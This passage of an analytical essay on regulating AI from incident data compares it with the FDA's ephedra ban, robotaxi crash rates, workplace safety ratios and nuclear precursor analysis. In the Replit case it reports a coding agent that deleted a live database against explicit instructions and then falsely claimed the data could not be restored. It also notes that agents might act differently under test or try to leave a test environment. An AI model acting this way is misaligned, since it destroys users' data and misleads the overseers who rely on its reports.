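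The FDA's warning that FAERS data cannot be used to calculate how often an event occurs therefore applies to these ratios too. They compare shares of reports, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that users face three times the risk. The FDA also cautions that reports may be incomplete, unverified or duplicated. An agency could reasonably use a high ratio to justify demanding a provider's logs, but it would have trouble defending a restriction based on the ratio alone.

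### Ephedra's share of reactions and sales

A comparison becomes more informative when it includes some measure of use. Bent, Tiedt and colleagues (2003), in *The relative safety of ephedra compared with other herbal products*, took a year of reports to US poison control centres and compared them with sales. Products containing ephedra accounted for 64% of adverse reactions to herbs in 2001, but only 0.82% of herbal sales. The researchers defined relative risk as the ratio of reactions to ephedra and to other herbs, divided by the ratio of their use. On the headline figures, that gives:

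(0.64 ÷ 0.36) ÷ (0.0082 ÷ 0.9918) ≈ 215

UCSF's *Restriction or ban of Ephedra supported* (2003), an announcement from the lead author's university, gives ephedra's share of reports as 62% and its risk as 200 times that of all other herbs combined. These figures are consistent, since a 62% share works out to a relative risk of about 197. Ephedra's relative risk ranged from 100 compared with kava to 720 compared with ginkgo. The 95% interval for the ginkgo comparison ran from 520 to 1,100, but it accounts only for chance, not for errors in the sales figures or differences in who calls a poison centre.

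Faulty reports matter less than the other problems. The Tan Sheet's *Ephedra Accounts For 64% Of AEs, But Only .82% Of Herbal Sales* (2003) relays the study author's answer to critics of the data, which was that removing 15% of the reports would leave the relative risks "exactly the same". That is true if ephedra and other herbs lose the same proportion of their reports, but a critic would want to remove ephedra reports. *Ephedra dangerous herb*, an article on a law firm's website, gives the counts as 1,178 reactions for ephedra and 664 for everything else. If the 15% were all ephedra reports, 276 would be removed and the relative risk would fall from 215 to about 164, too small a drop to help the manufacturers much.

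The sales figure is much less reliable. Relias Media's *Behind the Banning of Ephedra* cites a manufacturers' survey from 2000 which estimated that Americans had consumed 3 billion servings in a year, corresponding to about $6.8 billion in total sales. If $6.8 billion were 0.82% of herbal sales, Americans would have been spending about $830 billion a year on herbs. Even if the $6.8 billion covered five years, the implied figure would be about $166 billion a year, far more than they spent on supplements of every kind. The industry may have exaggerated its sales, and the years differ slightly, but these can't fully explain so large a gap. Perhaps the 0.82% left out some products or some ways of selling them.

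Bent told UCSF that the elevated risks were stable over a wide range of sales estimates, though the ratio does fall as ephedra's share of sales rises. According to To Your Health, a chiropractic newsletter, the risk was still 10 to 40 times higher even assuming an extremely high market share for ephedra. So a large error in the denominator would shrink the ratio by a factor of ten or more without changing the conclusion that ephedra carried a higher risk.

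Differences in reporting could shrink the ratio further. About 80% of calls to poison centres came from the general public, and the FDA had been investigating ephedra publicly since the 1990s. Someone with a racing heart who had read about ephedra was probably more likely to call than someone who felt unwell after taking ginkgo. This difference would have to be 215-fold to explain a ratio of 215 on its own, which is hard to believe. But if people were ten times as likely to report a reaction to ephedra, the range of 10 to 40 would become 1 to 4. The study is therefore strong evidence against either objection alone, but much weaker evidence against both together.

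Using sales to estimate doses may also bias the ratio, because a herb that is expensive per dose will look more heavily used than it is. People who took ephedra to lose weight or train harder may also have differed in health from people who took echinacea for a cold. The Tenth Circuit's 2006 decision upholding the FDA's ban, *Nutraceutical Corporation v. Von Eschenbach*, lists the study in a footnote with several others, so the ban never depended on this ratio being right.

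### Crashes per million miles

Rates are far easier to calculate when a company discloses its exposure. Robotaxis are the best example in AI, because mileage is a natural denominator and Waymo, the largest US operator, publishes its own. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

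Few people dispute the mileage. The disagreement is mostly about the human crash rate used for comparison. Robotaxi operators must report even minor crashes, while human drivers often do not call the police. The researchers therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that about 32% of such crashes never reach police records. This adjustment is reasonable, but it affects the result. If a company claims an 80% reduction with the adjustment, the reduction would be about 71% without it.

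It is also unclear which humans to compare with. The average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober, experienced driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. For a regulator deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, the average seems the better choice if robotaxis replace average trips. If they mostly replace professional taxi drivers, the average is too low a standard. The benchmark must also come from similar roads and places, since a rate from rural motorways would be a poor comparison for robotaxis in central San Francisco.

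The mileage was too small to support conclusions about deaths. US traffic kills roughly 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would produce about 0.7 deaths, with close to an even chance of none. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles before the chance of seeing no deaths fell below 5%. A company can therefore have good evidence about injuries and very little about the worst outcomes, even when everyone accepts the denominator.

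NHTSA warns that the data from its crash-reporting order are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company has or how far they travel. A company with 100 reported crashes over 50 million miles has 2 crashes per million miles, while one with 10 over 1 million miles has 10 per million. Ranking the two by number of reports would make the company with the lower crash rate look worse.

### Choosing a denominator for a general-purpose model

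Car crashes can be counted per mile driven, but general-purpose models have no equivalent unit, and the choice of unit can change the apparent risk enormously. Reports about ephedra posed the same problem on a smaller scale. An FDA statement repeats an industry estimate of 12 million users in 1999. Dividing the 1,178 poison-centre reports by that figure gives about one report per 10,000 users, while dividing them by the 3 billion servings gives about one per 2.5 million servings. A manufacturer would prefer the second rate and a campaigner the first.

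With AI, the choice can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents have the following records over a year (again, the numbers are invented).

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of lost files | 400 | 100 |
| Users | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Tool-using runs | 100 million | 5 million |
| Hours of autonomous work | 10 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million users | 200 | 500 |
| Incidents per million runs | 4 | 20 |
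| Incidents per million hours | 40 | 10 |

Agent B's risk is two and a half times Agent A's per user and five times as high per run, but only a quarter as high per hour. The comparison reverses per hour because people give Agent B two-hour jobs and Agent A six-minute ones. A customer deciding whether to start a job cares about the risk per run, while an insurer covering a customer for a year may care about the risk per user.

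For a rule, the best denominator is usually the activity that creates the opportunity for harm. An agent can destroy files only while it has permission to change them, so runs with that permission make a better denominator than all conversations, most of which involve no files. If the danger grows with the length of a job, hours may be better still. But hourly rates make faster agents look worse. An agent that makes the same number of mistakes on the same job in half the time has twice the hourly rate. An agency could avoid this by comparing agents on jobs of similar size.

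For a chatbot that encourages self-harm, the relevant exposure is the number of conversations in which the user raises the subject. By OpenAI's count, 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent. If all the harmful answers went to them, the rate among them would be nearly 670 times the rate among all users. A company that divided by all its users would therefore greatly understate the risk to this group. Some victims are not users, such as a business whose computers are broken into by someone else's AI agent. To measure that risk, an agency might divide by the number of runs in which the agent had internet access.

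The provider holds most of these data. It can usually count accounts, requests and the tools that its service ran, though one person may have several accounts and one business account may serve thousands of people. A customer who runs an agent on its own computers may be the only one who knows what permissions the agent had or how long it worked. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy, so nobody has a complete count. Developers know how many test runs they launched, so they have a reliable denominator for those runs, but test conditions may be very different from ordinary use.

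Since the reporting laws do not require usage figures, an agency may have to ask for them during the rulemaking, and it should define the unit itself. In the earlier example, version 3 of an agent had 24 confirmed incidents. If the provider reports 6 million runs in the regulated deployment, counting each job as one run, the rate is at least 4 per million runs, since unreported incidents could only raise it. If the provider instead counted every command as a run, and the agent issued 20 commands per job, the apparent rate would be 0.2 per million.

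An agency should ask the provider for several measures of product use, covering the same product version and months as the incidents, and have someone audit a sample of the underlying logs. If the provider refuses, the agency can estimate a range of use from surveys, billing records or web traffic and test whether its conclusion holds at both ends. A provider that thinks the range overstates its risk can disclose the real figure during the comment period.

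## Showing that the product caused the harm

Even an accurate rate does not show that the product caused the harm. Millions of Americans took supplements containing ephedra, and some of them would have had a stroke or heart attack anyway. In 1997 the FDA proposed dose limits for these supplements based on a handful of adverse-event reports, and it later had to withdraw the proposed limits. In 2004 it banned the supplements, using the reports only to support other evidence of danger, and the ban was upheld in court.

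### The 13 reports behind the dose limit

Ephedra is a plant that contains ephedrine and several related stimulants, together called ephedrine alkaloids, which act on the body much like adrenaline. Companies sold it for weight loss, energy and athletic performance. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 let them sell it without first showing it was safe, and they did not have to report the complaints they received to the FDA. To remove a supplement from the market, the FDA had to prove that it presented a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people used it as the label recommended, or in the ordinary way if the label gave no directions.

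By June 1997 the FDA had 864 reports about products thought to contain ephedra, more than for any other supplement. Some described strokes in young adults, who seldom have them. Over half the members of an FDA advisory committee had already concluded that nobody could identify a safe dose, and wanted the products off the market. The FDA instead proposed to prohibit products that had 8 milligrams or more of ephedrine alkaloids per serving, or whose directions called for a total of 24 milligrams or more a day. It also proposed a label warning against use for more than seven days and a ban on combining ephedra with caffeine or other stimulants.

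The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then reviewed the proposal. Its *Dietary Supplements* (1999) retraced how the FDA had arrived at 8 milligrams. Clinical trials suggested that 20 milligrams per dose could cause problems but gave no information about smaller doses. The FDA therefore tested 34 products connected with the reports, some from the people who had fallen ill and others from the market. Thirteen gave valid results below 20 milligrams. The agency saw a pattern of harm from about 10 milligrams upward, subtracted a margin for natural variation, and settled on 8.

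Nobody at the FDA had analysed whether ephedra caused those 13 events. In three cases a doctor had said the supplement was not responsible. Three people had similar problems before they took the product or well after they stopped. The agency tested one product two years after the event, by which time the manufacturer might have changed the recipe.

Three of the products in the auditors' list of the 13 cases contained about 2 milligrams or less per serving, and one of the reports on those products concerned a stroke. A limit of 8 milligrams would not have prevented that stroke even if ephedra had caused it, and if ephedra had not, the report should not have counted as evidence for the limit.

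The auditors also read a random sample of 92 of the 864 reports. The amount taken was missing from 39% of them, and 62% contained no medical records, so the FDA could not check whether another illness explained those events. The agency had counted an average of 81 serious events a year, but it had not recorded which reports it counted or given its doctors a common definition of "serious". It judged that ephedra was responsible for 80% of reported events, with a possible range of 27% to 90%. At those limits, ephedra would have caused between 22 and 73 of the 81 serious events a year. The CPSC's first magnet rule failed partly because its injury estimate had an even wider range.

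The GAO accepted that the number and type of reports justified looking at safety measures, and it found scientific evidence that ephedrine alkaloids affect the heart and nervous system. But it objected that the FDA had used reports as the only support for a specific dose. The agency had not done this in the five earlier rules that officials offered as examples. For a rule on iron supplements, the FDA had also used poison-centre data and the CPSC's hospital estimates. The seven-day limit had a different weakness, because the studies behind it described people who had taken ephedrine for months or years. In April 2000 the FDA withdrew the dose and duration limits, but it continued to investigate.

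### The evidence the FDA added

The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) relied mainly on a known mechanism. Ephedrine alkaloids mimic adrenaline, so they raise heart rate and blood pressure. Experiments showed that the supplements themselves had these effects, and doctors already knew that a sustained rise in blood pressure makes strokes and heart attacks more likely. The FDA concluded that the supplements increased the risk of both, even though no study had been large enough to count the extra cases.

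| Evidence | Finding | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology of ephedrine alkaloids | They raise heart rate and blood pressure | How many users would have a stroke or heart attack |
| Single-dose experiment on eight healthy adults | Average heart rate rose by up to 15 beats a minute after a supplement with ephedra and caffeine | The effects of long use, or of ephedra without caffeine |
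| Six-month weight-loss trial | More weight loss than with a placebo, but higher blood pressure | The risk of rare events such as strokes |
| Review of earlier research by the RAND Corporation | Two to three times the risk of palpitations, vomiting and psychiatric symptoms | Whether ephedra caused the strokes and deaths in the reports |
| Study of bleeding strokes | No increase in risk, except possibly at higher doses | Whether the result at higher doses was due to chance |
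| About 19,000 reports | Illnesses that a stimulant could explain, many of them at recommended doses | How often they occurred, and whether ephedra caused any particular case |

The six-month trial that manufacturers had often cited as proof that ephedra was safe turned out to be some of the best evidence against them, because participants who took ephedra had higher blood pressure than the placebo group even though their daily dose was below an industry association's recommended maximum.

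RAND's reviewers also identified 21 "sentinel events" in the adverse-event reports, including strokes, heart attacks and deaths. A report qualified only if it documented the event, showed that the person had taken ephedra or ephedrine within the previous 24 hours (for most kinds of event), and ruled out other explanations with reasonable certainty. Even for these events, RAND did not conclude that ephedra was the cause, and the FDA accepted that.

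About 16,000 of the 19,000 reports came from Metabolife, one of the largest sellers of ephedra, which had kept records of customers' calls. When the GAO examined these records in 2003, it found 14,684 that mentioned at least one adverse event, and 92 serious events such as heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths. Where the records gave a person's age, more than a third of the serious events involved someone under 30. Where they described how the product was used, most people had followed the company's guidelines. This weakened the manufacturers' argument that ephedra was dangerous only to people who misused it.

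The types of illness in Metabolife's records matched those that people had reported to the FDA. The two sets of reports had reached the agency by different routes, so a quirk of the FDA's reporting system was unlikely to explain the pattern. Publicity about ephedra could still have influenced both sets.

The Tenth Circuit called the reports "circumstantial evidence" that led the FDA to investigate. The reports then showed that users were suffering the kinds of harm expected from the product's mechanism. Even minor complaints, such as a racing heart, helped. A drug resembling adrenaline would produce that symptom, and it could be dangerous for someone with heart disease.

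A single report is more persuasive if the illness rarely occurs without the product. The FDA gave the example of drugs that damage the liver. Few people suffer this kind of injury without taking such a drug or catching a virus, which doctors can test for, so a few reports can reveal the problem. Strokes and heart attacks are common, so one report of a stroke after taking ephedra proves little. A report is also stronger if the symptoms stopped when the person gave up the product (dechallenge) and returned when the person took it again (rechallenge). One commenter calculated that 26% of the ephedra reports over four years documented dechallenge and 4% documented rechallenge.

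Manufacturers argued that the risk was negligible because 800 reports amounted to one for every 8 million servings. The FDA answered that it had no reliable figure for use, and that a study it had commissioned estimated that the agency received fewer than 1% of adverse events. Combining the manufacturers' rate with that estimate would give at least one event per 80,000 servings. But the FDA declined to calculate a rate, saying it only had to show that the risks outweighed the benefits.

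The FDA could do this because the benefits were so small. Over four to six months, people taking ephedra products with caffeine lost about two pounds a month more than people taking a placebo. No controlled study had lasted longer, and the FDA found no evidence that such a short-term loss reduced heart disease. Even a small risk of a stroke could outweigh so small a benefit. An AI regulator will seldom have such an easy comparison. Many people get a lot of value from coding agents and chatbots, so the regulator would probably have to show that these products cause harm and estimate how much.

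Some commenters wanted the FDA to wait for better studies. A working group at the National Institutes of Health had suggested comparing people who had suffered these injuries with people who had not, but estimated this would take four to eight years and cost $2 million to $4 million a year. The FDA replied that the existing evidence was sufficient, and that it would be unethical to give ephedra to people with heart disease to study its effects.

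### The dispute over low doses

There was much less evidence that small doses caused harm. The supplement maker Nutraceutical sold ephedra with a recommended dose of 10 milligrams or less a day, while the label of Metabolife's main product allowed up to 96. In 1999 the FDA hired a pharmacologist, Mario Inchiosa, to study the health effects. He started from an earlier experiment in which researchers infused adrenaline into people's blood. After adjusting for adrenaline's greater strength, he calculated that 9 milligrams of ephedrine a day could measurably raise heart rate and blood pressure. He concluded that no dose was known to be safe.

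A federal district court in Utah ruled for Nutraceutical in April 2005. According to the government's 2007 Supreme Court brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, by Clement, Keisler and colleagues, the court held that the FDA needed evidence about the particular dose on the label. It rejected Inchiosa's analysis as "a hypothetical mathematical model" and held that being unable to identify a safe dose does not prove that a given dose is dangerous. It also held that the statute did not let the FDA weigh risks against benefits.

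The Tenth Circuit reversed this decision in August 2006. It held that the word "unreasonable" required the FDA to weigh risks against benefits, and that the agency had shown that ephedra posed an unreasonable risk at any dose. Nutraceutical objected that the effects of a continuous infusion of adrenaline are weak evidence of the effects of swallowing a small pill. The court answered that Inchiosa had used peer-reviewed data and accepted principles of pharmacology, and had allowed generous margins of error. It left the choice between competing scientific views to the FDA.

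The district court had a point about the missing safe dose, because a lack of evidence for safety is not evidence of danger. Clement and colleagues answered that the FDA also had evidence of danger, since Inchiosa's calculation showed an effect at 9 milligrams. They also pointed out that the body completely absorbs swallowed ephedrine. But a pill and an infusion can produce different concentrations in the blood over time, and a measurable rise in heart rate is not necessarily harmful. The low-dose part of the ban therefore depended heavily on judicial deference to the agency and on the lack of any important benefit. It is weak support for an AI regulator who wants to extend a finding about one level of use to a much lower one.

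The Tenth Circuit read the statute using the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, but the result would probably have been the same without it, because the Tenth Circuit found the law clear and judges still defer considerably to agencies on scientific questions.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Nutraceutical's case in 2007. That year the Utah district court also rejected the company's remaining claims, including its complaint that the FDA had not given enough notice of a ban. The agency had listed a ban as an option in 1997 and had held five comment periods since then.

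### What a jury has to decide

By 2005, about 500 lawsuits over ephedra injuries and deaths had reached one federal court in New York. In such cases, a plaintiff normally has to prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause that type of injury, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this person's injury. Courts have often refused to accept case reports as proof of causation.

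In *Glastetter v. Novartis* (2001), a woman sued over a stroke she had after taking the drug Parlodel to stop producing milk after childbirth. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of her experts' testimony, which relied partly on case reports. It reasoned that such a report can show that a stroke followed the drug, but not that the drug caused it. The FDA had withdrawn its approval for this use of Parlodel, but the court gave that little weight because the agency acts on less proof than a plaintiff needs.

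The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, took a similar view in *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005). A jury had found for four people who had suffered strokes or a heart attack after taking Metabolife's ephedra product. The appeals court overturned the verdict because the plaintiffs' experts had relied on unreliable methods, including inferences from case reports and comparisons with other drugs. The FDA had used some of the same kinds of evidence to support its ban a year earlier.

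Judge Rakoff took a middle course in *In re Ephedra Products Liability Litigation*, the New York case. Manufacturers argued that only controlled studies with statistically significant results could prove that ephedra caused strokes and heart attacks. Rakoff agreed that nobody had proved causation by scientific standards, so he barred experts from claiming "medical certainty". But he let them testify that ephedra may contribute to strokes, heart injuries and seizures in some people, as long as they explained that later research might prove them wrong. The study of bleeding strokes, for example, found five times the risk above 32 milligrams of ephedra a day, but so few participants had taken that much that the result could have been due to chance. Rakoff thought a jury could consider such evidence alongside everything else.

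When the Tenth Circuit reviewed the FDA's ephedra ban, it asked whether the evidence made the agency's finding more likely true than not, which is also the usual standard in a private lawsuit. The Eighth Circuit's explanation that regulators need less proof therefore does not fit the ban very well. The bigger difference is what regulators and plaintiffs have to prove. The FDA had to prove that ephedra posed an unreasonable risk to its users, which it could do without identifying any victim.

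Suppose that 10 million people use a product and that 500 of them would have a stroke each year without it. (These numbers are invented.) The product increases the risk by 20%, so there are 600 strokes. A regulator can prevent 100 strokes a year by banning it. But if nothing distinguishes the patients from one another, the chance that the product caused any one patient's stroke is:

100 ÷ 600 ≈ 17%

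All 600 plaintiffs could lose their lawsuits, even though everyone agrees that the product causes 100 strokes a year. The chance that the product caused a particular plaintiff's stroke passes 50% only when the product more than doubles the risk, and some courts use that doubling as a threshold. A plaintiff can strengthen the case with individual evidence, such as tests that rule out the usual causes of a stroke.

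In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), shareholders accused the maker of the cold remedy Zicam of hiding reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, so investors had no reason to care about them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because doctors and regulators often act on such evidence, so a reasonable investor might want to know about it. The Court added that the mere existence of reports is not enough, and that their source, content and context matter. In this case, medical researchers had told the company about patients with the problem, and earlier studies had linked it to zinc, the active ingredient. The Court did not decide whether Zicam caused the loss of smell. For AI regulators, *Matrixx* supports taking a small number of well-documented reports seriously, but it does not lower the standard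 for restricting a product.

Officials can also overstate what reports show. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. He cited a staff review of deaths reported to a national database that accepts unverified reports, but the memo did not include case details. An internal memo is not binding, so a court would normally examine such a claim only if the FDA relied on it to restrict a vaccine. In the ephedra rule, by contrast, the FDA conceded that it generally could not attribute individual strokes or heart attacks to the product.

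### Reproducing an AI failure

An AI regulator can often run the kind of experiment that the FDA considered unethical. If an AI agent deletes a copy of a database in a test, nobody gets hurt.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then generated a false message that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

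The incident could have been caused by a model that fails to follow clear instructions, by Replit's decision to give it access to live data, or by something Lemkin did. An investigator would start with the logs, to confirm that the agent sent the deletion command and to see what it had read just before. The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked", deserves little weight, because a language model generates such a statement after the event and it may not reflect what led to the command.

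The investigator would then try to reproduce the failure on a copy of the system, with the same model version, instructions, conversation history and permissions. One attempt is not enough, because a model can respond differently each time. If the agent deletes the data in one run out of 1,000, the investigator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. A provider that fails to reproduce the deletion in 50 runs has therefore not shown that the report was false.

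Once the failure recurs, the investigator can change one condition at a time. The results below are invented.

| Test condition | Runs in which the agent deleted the data, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Original: version 3, clear instruction not to change the data, free access to the live database | 20 |
| Same, but with version 3.1 | 2 |
| Same as the original, but with a vague instruction | 35 |
| Same as the original, but a person must approve each deletion and refuses | 0 |

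Switching to version 3.1 prevents 90% of the deletions and requiring approval prevents all of them, so the model and the deployment are both partly responsible. The percentages add up to more than 100% because most of the deletions needed both a faulty model and dangerous permissions. The evidence about vague instructions is weaker, since chance alone would produce a gap of 15 or more about 4% of the time.

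These tests resemble dechallenge and rechallenge, except that the investigator can repeat them thousands of times. They also give a regulator more useful information than a verdict on who was to blame. If approval prevents every deletion and costs little, a rule could require it for all agents, whichever model they use. The investigator should still record how often the agent tried to delete the data, because a careless customer might approve the request.

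The ephedra statute applied to risks that arose when people followed the label or used the product in the ordinary way. An AI regulator could similarly account for misuse by sorting reports by whether customers had followed the provider's instructions. Lemkin's case is hard to describe as misuse, because he was using Replit's agent for its advertised purpose, building software through conversation, and had told it to leave the data alone. A customer who turned off an approval step despite a clear warning would be a better example of misuse, although a regulator might still act if many customers did the same.

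Reproduction has limits. A provider may have retired the model version or changed its hidden instructions, so a regulator should ask the provider early to preserve both. An agent might also behave differently if something in the copy reveals that it is a test. A failure rate of 20 in 1,000 applies only to the tested situation. The investigator chose that situation because it had already gone wrong once, so the rate cannot replace one measured from a random sample of real sessions.

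Harm that depends on a person's reaction is much harder to test. Investigators can check whether a chatbot would again encourage a user to attempt suicide, but they cannot observe what that person would have done without it. The FDA dealt with a similar difficulty by measuring blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Researchers could randomly give consenting adults one of two chatbot versions, under medical supervision, and measure changes in mood or willingness to seek help. But decades of research supported the link between blood pressure and strokes, and a regulator would need good evidence that these changes predict self-harm.

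## Estimating severe accidents from near misses

The incident data discussed so far describe past harm, such as lost files or injured children. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe that no AI system has yet caused, a regulator has only smaller failures and near misses to work with. Safety engineers have tried to estimate the risk of rare disasters from such events for almost a century, and their most developed methods are for nuclear reactors. Each of their methods depends on conditions that AI systems only partly meet.

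### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known rule relating severe accidents to less serious ones. For every accident that causes a major injury, he wrote, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause no injury at all. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many have concluded that preventing small accidents will prevent serious ones in proportion.

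The published ratios of minor to serious injuries are unreliable. The files that Heinrich used appear to be lost, so nobody can check his count. He also called an injury "major" if someone had reported it to an insurer or a state compensation office, so his ratio does not measure deaths. In the 1960s Frank Bird analysed about 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies and found ten minor injuries for each serious one. A factory with 290 minor injuries a year should therefore expect 10 serious ones by Heinrich's ratio and 29 by Bird's.

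A more basic objection is that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. Suppose nearly all the minor injuries at a factory are slips and cuts, but the factory also has a tank that could explode. Better flooring and gloves reduce the minor injuries by 90%. Heinrich's ratio then predicts 90% fewer serious injuries, but the tank is as likely to explode as before.

Later research supports a narrower version of the idea. Bellamy (2015) studied about 23,000 workplace accidents in the Netherlands and found that minor accidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. Someone studying fatal falls from ladders can learn from falls that people survived, but not from burns. Yorio and Moore (2018) found that among more than 25,000 US mining sites, those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a fatal accident. This helps an inspector decide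 which mine to visit first, but it does not show that preventing the minor injuries would prevent the deaths, because poor management could be causing both.

The AI Incident Database includes faked videos, robotaxi crashes and dangerous medical advice. A regulator could not estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon by multiplying the database's total by a fixed ratio of severe accidents to incidents.

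### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and its vapour exploded. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured.

The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded that this figure had misled BP about how safely the refinery handled its chemicals. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, reached much the same conclusion about all of BP's US refineries. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. The rate could fall in 2004 even though three workers died at the site that year, because it counts a death as one case, the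 same as a cut hand.

Other events at the refinery were far more informative. The unit's vent system had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004, and operators had often let the liquid in the tower rise too high during earlier start-ups. These events involved most of the same steps that led to the explosion, but BP did not investigate the start-ups as near misses. An AI agent's attempt to leave its test environment would be comparable to the overfilled tower, while wrong answers to customers would be more like slips and falls.

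### How precursor analysis works

Nuclear engineers estimate how likely each near miss was to become a severe accident, rather than applying a fixed ratio. They want to prevent core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. Plants must report certain failures to their licensing agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts search these reports for precursors, which are events that completed part of a path to core damage.

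Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside electricity while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator starts and nothing is damaged. (The plant and its numbers are invented.) An analyst lists what failed, then draws an event tree, a diagram that branches at each remaining safeguard according to whether it works. In this simple tree, only the path where every remaining safeguard fails leads to core damage.

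| Step on the path | What happened that day | Probability of failure in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power | Lost | 1 |
| Generator A | Under repair | 1 |
| Generator B | Started | 0.05 |
| Steam-driven cooling pump | Worked | 0.04 |
| Crew restores power in time | Succeeded | 0.5 |

The analyst assigns a probability of 1 to anything that failed and the usual failure rate to anything that worked, because it could have failed that day. Multiplying the column gives a conditional core damage probability of 0.001, so about one such event in 1,000 would end in core damage. If a tree has several paths to core damage, the analyst adds their probabilities.

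The method also covers faults that nobody needed to respond to. If a monthly test finds that generator B would not have started, analysts generally assume that it had been out of action since the last successful test. They then work out how likely the plant was to lose outside power in that month. If this happens once in 25 years on average, the chance is about 1 in 300. Core damage would also require generator A, the pump and the crew all to fail, which brings its probability to about 3 in a million. The analyst then subtracts the small risk that the plant would have run with generator B working.

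The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) classes an event as a precursor if the probability of it leading to core damage is at least 1 in a million, with a higher threshold for some events that shut down the reactor. If the probability is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant precursor", which the agency reports to Congress. Analysts also check whether two faults overlapped, since a broken generator is much more dangerous while the other one is under repair. This requires knowing when each fault began and ended, which AI incident reports seldom include.

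To estimate how often core damage happens across all plants, analysts can add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the time the reactors operated:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years

Three precursors with probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in 400 reactor-years give:

(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.000028

The estimated rate is about 2.8 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The first precursor contributes 90% of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the analyst assessed that event correctly.

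The formula can also count the same risk twice. Suppose plants lose power 1,000 times, and the backup fails 1% of the time. There will be about ten accidents and 990 near misses. If an analyst counts each accident as 1 and each near miss as 0.01, the sum is 19.9, nearly double the true number. Counting all 1,000 events as 0.01, however they ended, gives the correct total of ten. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three of the alternatives statisticians have proposed, using US data from 1990 to 1993.

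### The first US estimate

In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka applied the method to about 19,400 reports from US plants between 1969 and 1979. They selected 529 for detailed review, found 169 precursors among them, and classed 52 as significant. About 38% of the significant precursors involved human error.

Three events contributed much of the risk. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged the reactor core. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned through the cables of many safety systems. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, failed instruments misled operators, and the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, boiled dry. The NRC now estimates that the Browns Ferry fire had a 40% chance of leading to core damage and that the Rancho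 Seco event had a 30% chance.

Minarick and Kukielka estimated that core damage had occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. According to the report's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

The Institute for Nuclear Power Operations, an industry group, reviewed the study and called the estimate 30 times too high, according to *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an internal NRC memo (Minogue, 1983). The institute argued that the event trees did not match the equipment in real plants, that operators were better at improvising than the study assumed, and that some of the events did not matter. These criticisms were reasonable. But the institute also added reactor-years up to 1982 to the denominator without adding any precursors from those extra years, which lowers the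 rate whether or not the plants had become safer. It also counted the benefit of repairs made after Three Mile Island, which are relevant to future risk but could not have reduced the risk in the 1970s.

After the reviews, the estimate fell by less than a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Engineering studies of individual plants, which calculate risk from the design, averaged about 0.3. Minogue considered the two results compatible if one left out the three largest events, assuming that plants had fixed the problems behind them. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, because excluding those events removes most of the study's evidence about how serious accidents develop.

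The memo called the core damage frequency the least reliable result of the programme. Analysts can observe less of the later steps in an event tree and have to calculate more. Even the failure rate of one important cooling system came from only eight events. The method was more reliable for identifying the most dangerous events, and the list of 52 held up reasonably well. It reduced 19,400 reports to a short list of problems for the NRC to fix, and an AI regulator may also find such a list more useful than a frequency estimate.

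A numerical ranking can mislead. In 1980 another Browns Ferry reactor failed to shut down properly when operators tried to shut it down. Analysts gave the event a probability of only about 3 in 10,000 of leading to a severe accident, mainly because the fault had not existed for long. The agency still considered the event important because it raised doubts about the shutdown system.

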